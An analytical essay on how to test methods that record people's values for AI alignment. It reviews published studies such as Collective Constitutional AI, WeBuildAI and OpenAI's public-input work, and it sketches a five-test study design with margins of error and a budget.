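Suppose a father endorses a record saying he values dinner with his children, but he takes work calls at dinnertime four evenings out of five. He may have endorsed the record because it flatters him, his employer may give him no choice about the calls, or the record may omit something that matters to him as much as dinner, such as earning enough to keep the family in their house. The same gap between what people express and what they do may explain why long interviews predicted so little about individual choices in economic games.

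An assistant that offered to decline his evening calls would help to separate these explanations. If he switches the feature on and leaves it on, he has acted on the recorded value once that became easy. If he switches it off within a week, even though his employer wouldn't have minded, the recorded value looks more like an aspiration than a priority. The tester could also ask whether he still endorses a more demanding statement, such as "You would turn down a client worth £5,000 a year to be home by six".

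### A better method has to disagree with the old one

Agreement with an established questionnaire is usually a good sign, but a new method that agreed with it perfectly could not improve on it. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions work poorly for some environmental values, especially ethical ones. If so, a method that lets people tell stories could reveal convictions that a survey misses, and the two methods would disagree about the values that the stories captured better.

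Doctors have the same problem when a new diagnostic test competes with the reference standard, the best test already in use. If a new scan finds tumours that the old one misses, a researcher who treats the old scan as the truth will count every extra tumour as a false alarm. *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) recommends concentrating on the patients about whom the two tests disagree, and settling those cases with a "fair umpire". This is a further source of evidence that can be imperfect but must not favour either test, such as how the illness develops or whether the patient responds to treatment.

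Medicine has no settled procedure for this either. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to establish a new standard. Their proposed workflow begins with deciding what the standard is for.

When two methods disagree about people's values, a tester can compare how well each predicts new decisions. Suppose the tester has a survey record and an interview record for each of 100 people. For each person, the tester finds a new pair of patients for whom the two records give opposite predictions, then asks the person to decide between them. If the interview record is right for 64 people and the survey record for the other 36, the interview is probably the better method, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven less than one time in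 100.

Overall accuracy could easily hide this result. If the two records agree on 90% of pairs, the interview's advantage on the remaining 10% gives it an overall lead of only 2.8 percentage points (0.10 × (64 − 36)).

The test that decides between the two methods also has to use a format that favours neither. A forced choice between two columns of figures would favour a survey made of such choices, and a conversation with the chatbot that ran the interview would favour the interview. The tester could instead describe both patients in a short letter and ask the participant to advise the hospital.

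### Approval of a poor record

Participants can be satisfied with a process even when the values it produces are inconsistent. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums at which West Germans expressed the values they thought should guide long-term energy policy. The participants felt comfortable with the procedure, but the values they gave formally, through a numerical model, conflicted substantially with those they gave informally. They were eager to resolve the conflicts, which speaks well of the forums. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed these conflicts.

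The same could happen even if the organisers treat people well. Suppose a hospital's staff listen carefully to 200 patients, but a programming error then swaps the weights for waiting time and dependents. Patients who rate the process before seeing the result will rate it as highly as if the weights were correct. The hospital should first show the participants which patients would receive kidneys under the recorded weights. It could also show a random half of the participants a deliberately wrong version for comparison, and correct it afterwards.

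### Questions too coarse to register a difference

Nearly everyone asked whether saving lives is important will say yes, and will give the same answer a month later. These answers are stable, but they don't help a hospital choose between two patients.

Questions that ask for a number can have the same weakness. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviews studies in which people stated what they would pay for public or private benefits. In one large survey, people would pay only 57% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. In another study, people would pay about 20% more for a car safety device that reduced the risk of injury three times as much. People seem to answer according to how important the cause is and largely ignore the amount.

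Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) describe a more extreme case in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. Researchers asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard financial loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, so if people had a dollar figure in mind, the second group's multiples should have been 100 times as high. Instead, the two groups gave almost the same multiples. They rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, which implies a loss of $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. The answers are good evidence of which deaths people consider worse, but almost no evidence of what they would spend to prevent them.

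Making a question more abstract might also make its answers more stable. Aydin (2018), in *Improving Temporal Consistency of Preferences*, proposes that people's preferences are more consistent when they think about something abstractly, without its context, than when they think about it concretely. If that is right, a developer could improve a retest score just by removing details. A tester should therefore compare the stability of equally detailed questions, and check that answers change when something relevant does. In the kidney survey, the tester could raise Patient B's expected gain from 5 years of life to 15. If nobody switches to Patient B, people may have firm priorities, or they may be ignoring the figure.

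### Reading patterns of results

When the criteria conflict, the most useful next test is one for which the possible explanations predict different results.

| Result | Likeliest explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable but rejected | The person misreads the question the same way each time, relies on a shortcut, or dislikes an accurate but unflattering description | Reword the question. Then show her the decisions that follow from the record and ask which ones she would change. |
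| Endorsed but unstable | The record is vague enough to fit either answer, the cases are close calls, or she is still forming a view | Offer another person's record as a foil. Then ask about easy and hard cases on at least three occasions. |
| Predictive but not endorsed | She acts from habit or lacks better options, the record shows a prejudice she disowns, or it only predicts what most people do | Compare the predictions with the commonest choice. Then observe a choice from which the suspected obstacle is absent. |
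| Approved but no better than a foil | The text is flattering or general, people read it carelessly, or they liked the process and were being polite | Make the statements specific enough to be wrong, plant some errors, and ask for corrections before asking for approval. |

Two participants may give stable answers but reject their records for different reasons. One has misunderstood the line about the waiting list, and the other marks down obese patients without realising it. Clearer wording will change the first participant's choices but not those of the second, whose record accurately describes how she chooses. If she sees those decisions and wants to reverse them, the developer has learned that the record doesn't match what she accepts.

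*AI and My Values* illustrates why approval needs a comparison. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, although the AI's scores matched their questionnaire answers only moderately. They may have noticed something the questionnaire missed, or the AI may simply have impressed them, and we can't tell which from their conviction alone.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that running every check on a large dataset is expensive, and they suggest repeating a small subset of the questions or targeting a few checks. It makes sense to start the follow-up tests with rewording and foils, which need only a few more minutes from each participant, and to observe real choices only if the explanation is still unclear.

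### Which criterion should win

Sometimes further testing doesn't remove the conflict, because the criteria reflect different views about what makes a record of someone's values correct.

Economists have traditionally trusted choices because choosing one thing means giving up another, while people can praise clean air in a survey without giving up anything. Researchers who rely on choices also don't have to decide whose reasons are good. They can check a survey against a standard from economic theory, the price of a good in a freely working market. Gregory and colleagues accept that market prices can represent people's preferences fairly well for groceries. But people have less market experience with cars and homes, and none with endangered species, so the link between values and money weakens and may disappear.

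The main objection to relying on choices is that they can depend on much besides the value in question. In one study that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of people either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or answered zero, even though they reported strong values for it on other scales. Someone might answer this way because they think the polluter should pay, not because they are indifferent to pollution. Baron similarly points out that life insurance payments and lost wages leave out what a life is worth to the person living it, and that people don't buy their own lives in a market. Recording more choices doesn't always help, because Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone don't show why someone's preferences changed.

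Supporters of reflective endorsement think that when the criteria disagree, the person's own endorsement should decide. They argue that if a value is a standard by which she judges her choices, choosing against it doesn't show that she lacks it. She is also best placed to notice when a method has recorded one of her habits as a principle. Many philosophers reason about ethics in a similar way, using a method called reflective equilibrium. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong explain, a person revises her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. They point out that this can't succeed if she keeps making incompatible judgments about the same case, so reflective endorsement requires stability too, at least by the end of the process.

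However, reflection may not settle anything, and it doesn't always serve people well. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which people chose an art poster to take home. Those who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each poster were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later than those who hadn't. A poster matters less than a moral conviction, but a developer can't assume that the answer a person has reasoned about most is the one she will be glad of. Two interviewers could also lead the same person to different conclusions, and she could sincerely endorse both.

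When a single policy binds many people, there is a good case for democratic approval, because even perfect records of their values can't show who should give way. The people affected also have a claim to decide which considerations count. Gregory and colleagues would rather have the affected groups name these considerations than leave the choice to experts or researchers, which they note is the usual practice in conventional environmental surveys. But a majority can approve a policy that wrongs a minority, and its approval doesn't make the records accurate. If 90 of 100 participants approve a summary of the group's values, it may still misdescribe the other ten. A vote also can't establish whether a particular patient would want a ventilator.

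All three views assume that there is something for the record to match, whether in people's choices, their considered judgment or their collective will. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) argues that because people often construct preferences when asked, preference measurement needs a "building code", a set of guidelines to prevent known faults in how people construct their answers. An evaluator using such a code would check how people constructed their answers, much as a building inspector checks foundations and wiring, instead of comparing the answers with a pre-existing preference.

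Gregory and colleagues had already proposed rules of this kind for putting a monetary value on environmental damage. Under these rules, a good method should cover all the kinds of value people see in the place, and few people should refuse to answer. It should also exclude irrelevant considerations, leave the technical facts to experts, and ask a question that fits the decision.

They illustrate their approach with a pollutant that kills fish in Lake Michigan. Small groups of affected people first list what they have lost, such as scenery, fishing jobs and genetic diversity. The analyst finds a measure for each loss (for scenery, it might be the number of dead fish per acre of beach), and the groups score the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. They then weight the losses by how much each matters compared with the others. If someone considers one loss twice as bad as a second, and the second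 four times as bad as a third, the analyst checks that she considers the first eight times as bad as the third. The analyst converts the total into dollars using a loss with a known price, such as a ton of fish. Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see which disagreements affect the total most.

This approach gives a tester something to check even when people had no figure in mind beforehand. A participant who has never compared waiting time with years of life can't confirm that a record matches her old view, but she can say whether the interviewer mentioned everything that matters to her and pointed out her contradictions. But two teams could follow the code faithfully and still build different values for the same person, and a hospital couldn't choose between them using the code alone.

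Baron also doubts that constructed answers show an absence of values. Someone may care about wild animals but not know how an oil spill affects sea otters, so she has to guess when a survey asks what preventing a spill is worth. She constructs her answer from a value she already held. Baron therefore thinks it is too early to give up trying to measure values accurately. His view seems right for many broad convictions, but the building code is more useful for exact trade-offs that few people have considered.

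There is little evidence so far about how well the code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tested a procedure based on the code with two managers of oyster habitats. The procedure was meant to reduce the prominence effect, in which people choosing between options give too much weight to the feature they consider most important. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of this effect, but two people are too few to show that the procedure works in general.

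### The same scores in three uses

Which of these views is right depends on the purpose of the survey. Gregory and colleagues suspect that the amount people would pay to restore a damaged habitat depends strongly on whether the cause was natural or a careless spill by a chemical company people detest. A survey meant to forecast a public vote on the repairs should record this reaction, because it will affect how people vote, but a survey meant to set legal damages should exclude it, because under the American law the paper discusses, the amount owed doesn't depend on who is to blame. The same answers could therefore be valid for the forecast and invalid for the court. Payne and colleagues likewise hold that their building code for measuring preferences must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction.

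An invented example shows how this affects scoring. A company has a chatbot interview 200 adults for 40 minutes each about how they weigh comfort, independence, privacy and honesty. It then asks them for yes-or-no judgments on new cases about medical treatment, household decisions and how a chatbot should answer strangers. It also combines their records into draft rules for a public AI model. For simplicity, the scores are the same for every subject.

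| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same judgment four weeks later | 84% | 53% if the two sets of answers were unrelated |
| Same judgment four weeks later, reworded | 82% | 84% with identical wording |
| New judgments predicted correctly | 78% | 62% by always predicting the commonest answer |
| Everyday choices predicted correctly | 60% | 58% by always predicting the commonest choice |
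| Own record preferred to a stranger's | 75% | 50% by guessing |
| Process behind the draft rules considered fair | 71% | 88% of those whose preferred rules won, 45% of the others |

**Predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes.** A hospital wants to know which treatments a patient would accept if she could no longer speak for herself. The claim is about her judgment, so the most important result is the record's 78% accuracy in predicting judgments. That is 73% of the possible gain over always guessing the most common answer ((78 − 62) / (84 − 62)). If patients' relatives get 70% right on the same cases, the record is good enough for the family and doctors to use as one piece of evidence. Its poor prediction of everyday choices hardly matters, because what she buys or how she spends her evenings is weak evidence of whether she would want a ventilator.

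The hospital shouldn't rely on the record alone, since 22 predictions in 100 are still wrong. It needs to know how many of these errors would lead to treatment the patient would refuse, and how many would lead to withholding treatment she wants, a mistake that may be impossible to reverse. It should also show each patient her record while she can still correct it, and repeat the interview every year or so, because stability over four weeks doesn't guarantee stability over ten years.

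**Setting a personal assistant's defaults.** The company now wants to use the same records to decide which meetings an assistant accepts, which groceries it reorders and when it shares the user's location. For this use, the records need to predict what people tend to choose, and they don't do that well enough. Predictions based on them are correct for about 60 choices in 100, compared with about 58 if everyone gets the most popular setting. Saving the user two corrections in every 100 choices doesn't justify a 40-minute interview about her private life. Mistakes also do little harm here, as Keswani and colleagues observe when they compare a poor film recommendation with a poor allocation of medical resources. The assistant could start with the popular settings and learn from her corrections.

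The verdict changes if she asks the assistant to help her live differently, for example by leaving crisps out of the weekly order. The record should then be judged by what she accepts on reflection, and it may be what she wants even if it fails to predict what she buys now. The finding that 75% of participants preferred their own record to a stranger's gives some support for this use, but it doesn't show that any particular aim in her record is right. The assistant should ask her to confirm each aim before acting on it, and ask her a month later whether she is glad it did.

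**Writing rules for a public model.** The company claims that people can accept the rules even when they disagree with them. Errors about individuals matter less here than in the hospital, because random errors partly cancel out when the company combines 200 records, though misunderstandings that many people share do not. The overall approval of 71% combines 106 of the 120 people whose preferred rules won with only 36 of the 80 whose rules lost. Most of those who disagree with the rules consider the process unfair, and nobody outside the 200 has had a say.

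The draft rules therefore fail, even though the same interviews were good enough to inform the hospital. A more accurate interview wouldn't solve this. The company would have to find out what the 80 objected to, consult people outside the group, and perhaps leave some questions to each user instead of making a rule for everyone. It should also set the pass mark for each use before it sees the results. Otherwise it could advertise the 78% to hospitals, the 75% to people buying the assistant and the 71% to the public, and leave out the 60% and the 45%.

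## Which tests AI-oriented methods have faced

The company in that example had a result for every criterion. No developer of a real AI-oriented method has published as much, and most methods have faced no more than three of the five tests. In the table below, "tested" means researchers collected suitable data from people whose values they had recorded, whether or not the method did well. "Partly" means they ran an indirect, accidental or much weaker version of the test. "Not found" means the main published accounts report no such test. The last row covers a newer method from OpenAI. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, in which members of the public write and rate criteria for a good chatbot reply.

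| Method | Stability | Agreement across methods | Prediction | Endorsement | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise moral choices | Tested | Partly | Tested | Not found | Not found |
| RLHF ratings | Partly | Tested | Partly | Partly | Not found |
| Language-model interviews (GATE) | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found | Not found |
| Moral graph | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly | Tested |
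| Collective Constitutional AI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| WeBuildAI | Not found | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly |
| Interview-based simulations | Partly | Partly | Tested | Not found | Not found |
| Profiles inferred from chats or writing | Not found | Tested | Not found | Tested | Not found |
| Crowd-written criteria (CoVal) | Not found | Partly | Tested | Not found | Not found |

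Some of these verdicts are debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues found repeated RLHF ratings in existing data, but the repeats weren't planned as a retest. GATE's participants judged new cases minutes after their interviews. Park and colleagues repeated their survey and games but not the two-hour interview, so we don't know whether a second interview would produce the same record. They are also the only ones in the table who checked predictions against choices with money at stake.

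Researchers who study individual choices have mostly run the statistical tests, while those who consult the public have mostly asked whether people accept the result. WeBuildAI is the main exception, but only 15 people completed every session.

### Measuring values without defining them

A developer can't test whether a method has captured people's values without first defining values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and kept those that dealt substantively with values. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

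Of the papers reviewed, 90% treat values as measurable, but 79% neither define nor describe them. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers. About half (53%) treat values as unchanging, which leaves little reason to ask anyone the same question twice. Among the papers that used human raters, 77% don't state how many.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The two readers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable (kappa 0.54) and 75% of the time on whether it defines them (kappa only 0.22). The review counts a paper as treating values as measurable only if it assumes that numbers can capture them with negligible loss of precision. Few researchers would say that outright, so the readers often had to infer it from the methods. The search also started from papers on human feedback, so it was bound to find many that rely on preferences.

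The main finding is still credible. The readers would have to have missed a definition in at least 28 of the 94 papers for most of the papers to contain one.

### Evaluating Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a way of training a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals through Polis. They then removed duplicate, irrelevant and unclear statements, leaving 275.

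Polis divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement that everyone in one group and half of the other supports scores only 0.50. The researchers kept statements scoring at least 0.723, to match the number of ideas (95) in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss.

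They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and gender. Paid raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models differed slightly on a second scale, but it is unclear which did better because the scale is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text and harmfulness in its table.

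None of these results shows whether the public model behaves as the 1,002 participants wanted. A company could reduce bias without consulting anyone, and the raters, who were not the participants, judged the replies by their own standards. The public model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. This could be read as a failure to represent the public or as a success in following the participants, who had asked for impartiality. Huang and colleagues think the model matched less well because it more often declined to give political opinions.

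The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. Their closest evidence comes from prompts two of them wrote to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but hand-picked prompts can't show how often the model follows that principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, notes that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

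There is a similar gap between the participants and the constitution, because the researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and gave them all equal weight, although people probably cared about some more than others. They leave comparison with other elicitation methods to future work. In the meantime, they could invite a few hundred participants back, show them unlabelled replies from both models, and ask which replies better follow the principles they voted for.

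### Choosing between two models of oneself

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let participants judge the result. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. They asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations how an algorithm should choose where each donation goes. They report that 15 of the 23 people who started completed all the individual sessions.

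Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and five other factors. A statistical model then estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. In a second session, participants wrote their own rule by assigning points to the factors. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their statistical models, since writing the rule had changed some people's views. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter.

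Before the third session, participants made 50 new choices. The researchers showed them the learned model and the written rule as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the two disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people said the learned model represented them better, and five picked the written rule. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about three times in ten, so the result doesn't show that either method is better.

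For the 14 people with complete data, the learned models predicted 83% of the new choices on average and the written rules 78%. But one man rejected a learned model that was right 90% of the time in favour of a rule that was right 76% of the time, because he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers and thought that policy should follow from principles. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the wrong model for him, at least by his own account. A member of staff chose her learned model, which gave more weight to travel time, over her written rule, which favoured poorer areas. She found the rule appealing as an ideal, but thought the learned model reflected what was most important in practice.

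The researchers' procedure has weaknesses as a test of endorsement. Reviewing each model's mistakes probably steered participants towards the more accurate one, and many had built their learned model last, so it reflected their latest thinking. Participants didn't have to distinguish their own model from a stranger's, and they had to call one model better even if both were poor.

The evidence on legitimacy comes from interviews. All the participants said the organisation's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer. One volunteer called it fair but trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. A donor considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, an advantage that a company consulting thousands of strangers online wouldn't have. The people who eat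 the donated food took no part, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them.

### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

Larger consultations have followed. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of up to 20 prompts. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from a match between the rules and people's values. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the rules and adopted some, but didn't check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI lists legitimacy as an unresolved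 concern.

In CoVal, the same participants wrote and rated the criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was that the reply should cite real trials. To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 685 of the original participants and 297 new people rank fresh sets of replies to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the reply that met more of the crowd's criteria, weighted by importance, a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

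The researchers also report that the scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. Averages are easier to predict than one person's judgment, so the lower figure is the better guide to individuals. Neither figure shows whether a participant's own criteria describe her. The researchers could check this by testing whether a returning participant's own ratings predict her new rankings better than a stranger's ratings do.

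The largest gap in these consultations is still the lack of evidence that people's answers are stable. The 685 people who returned to OpenAI's study judged new sets of replies, so the study didn't retest their earlier answers. In an update on earlier grants for experiments in public input, OpenAI reports that many teams found that opinion changed often, even from day to day. Unless researchers ask the same people the same questions again, it's hard to tell whether such shifts come from people changing their minds, careless answers or a different mix of participants.

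Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and plans to repeat the survey regularly. The repeats will track public opinion, but they will show how stable individuals' answers are only if some of the same people respond again. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, so volunteers who rate a company's consultation as highly legitimate may be unusual.

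### When the name of a test is misleading

A published claim that a method is "stable" or has "predictive validity" isn't enough to fill a cell in the table. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Psychometrics for Values, a method that infers people's values from what they write. A language model breaks a text into short statements of the author's views, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model decides whether each statement supports or opposes a given value, and the method averages the results. The researchers applied it to 791 blogs and reported success on four standard tests, three of which need a closer look.

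**Stability.** In 86.6% of cases, a statement's stance on a value, for or against, matched its author's overall score for that value. This measures consistency within one body of writing, whereas a retest would compare writing from two periods. The figure is also high partly because the overall score is an average of those same statements. If nine of an author's ten statements about tradition support it, the score will normally be positive and 90% of the statements will match it.

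**Concurrent validity** is agreement with another measure taken at about the same time. Ye and colleagues compared their scores with those from an older method that counts words associated with each value. For the four broad values, the correlations between the two measures of the same value were 0.04, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09. With 791 blogs, unrelated scores would often produce correlations of up to 0.07 in either direction. The researchers concede that the correlations are weak but count them as support because most have the expected sign. The results look worse under Campbell and Fiske's comparison. The older method's score for self-enhancement (success and power) correlated at 0.05 with the new method's score for openness to change, which is higher than the correlation between the two measures of openness (0.04). The word counts may be at fault, since they miss a pupil's pride in a teacher's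 praise if she never uses a word like "achievement", but in that case they are a poor standard for validating the new method.

The researchers define **predictive validity** as how well a test predicts future behaviour or outcomes. They checked whether men and women scored higher on the values that earlier studies associate with each, such as power for men and benevolence for women. They did not compare the scores with any choices the writers made later. A program that guessed each writer's gender from their text and then assigned stereotypical values would pass this test without measuring anyone's values. A test of predictive validity could infer values from a blogger's early posts and use them to predict decisions she describes months later, such as whether she takes a better-paid job far from her family.

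### One study with all five tests

A single study could fill every cell in a row of the table. Suppose a foundation wants an AI system to help divide its money between health programmes according to the public's values. Grants suit such a study better than kidney allocation because participants can make real decisions about them. The researchers would compare a survey of pairwise choices with a chatbot interview, aiming for 400 people who complete both waves. They should recruit 600, since about two-thirds of OpenAI's original participants returned for its second study.

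1. The researchers write down what they claim each record shows and set a pass mark for each test.
2. In the first wave, participants make 30 choices between programmes and spend 40 minutes with the chatbot, in random order. The random order shows whether one method influences answers to the other.
3. The researchers turn each method's results into a one-page record for each person, use both records to predict her answers in the second wave, and store the predictions where nobody can change them. They also count how often the two records make the same prediction, and compare this with records from two different people.
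4. Four weeks later, participants repeat six of their earlier choices with identical wording and six with new wording.
5. They make 20 new choices, including some on which their two records disagree. Then they decide which of two real programmes will receive $10 from the researchers.
6. A random 100 participants repeat the interview. Someone who doesn't know which records belong together then tries to match each person's second record with her first.
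7. Participants read four unlabelled pages in the same style: their two records, a stranger's record and a description of the average participant. They say which fits best, or that none does, and correct any errors.
8. The researchers explain how they combined the records into a draft policy and which programmes would receive money. Participants rate the choice of people consulted, the running of the process and the result. So do 400 people who took no part, including some who use the programmes.

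Participants make all their choices before they see a record, because a false record can change what they want. The legitimacy questions come last because people need to know who won and who lost before they can answer them. Afterwards, the researchers reveal which pages were foils.

The margin of error for a percentage depends on the number of people:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 85% of 400 people give the same answer to a repeated question, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 3.5 percentage points. The true figure probably lies between 81.5% and 88.5%, so the method would meet a threshold of 80% but not one of 83%. With 200 people the margin would be 4.9 points, and with 100 it would be 7. The second interviews can therefore reveal a badly unstable method but not a slightly unstable one. Small groups also make the legitimacy ratings imprecise. If the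 policy goes against 160 participants and 60% of them still call the process fair, the margin is 7.6 points. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for the loss of the 200 people who drop out, who may be less consistent than those who stay.

At $15 an hour, payments to participants and programmes would come to $20,000. Staff, recruitment fees and the chatbot would cost extra.

| Part of the study | People and time | Cost |
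|---|---|---|
| Survey of choices, first wave | 600 people, 20 minutes | $3,000 |
| Interview, first wave | 600 people, 40 minutes | $6,000 |
| Repeated and reworded choices | 400 people, 10 minutes | $1,000 |
| New choices | 400 people, 10 minutes | $1,000 |
| Real donation | 400 people, 5 minutes, plus $10 each | $4,500 |
| Second interview | 100 people, 40 minutes | $1,000 |
| Records and foils | 400 people, 15 minutes | $1,500 |
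| Legitimacy questions, participants | 400 people, 10 minutes | $1,000 |
| Legitimacy questions, non-participants | 400 people, 10 minutes | $1,000 |

The easiest way to save money is to pay out only one donation in ten, chosen by a lottery that participants know about in advance. This saves $3,600, and every choice could still lead to a real donation. If money is still short, the researchers should keep the repeated and reworded choices, the new choices and the foils, which together cost less than the first round of interviews. These test how consistent people are, whether a record predicts choices better than the most common answer does, and whether people can tell their own record from someone else's.

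A team that plans to use only the interview could recruit 300 people and expect 200 to return. The first session would take 50 minutes, including the dozen choices that participants will repeat later, and the second would take 35. This would cost $5,500, but it would not test whether a second interview produces the same record or whether people act on that record when money is at stake. If the records will shape a policy for other people, the team should spend another $1,000 to ask 200 participants and 200 people who took no part the legitimacy questions.
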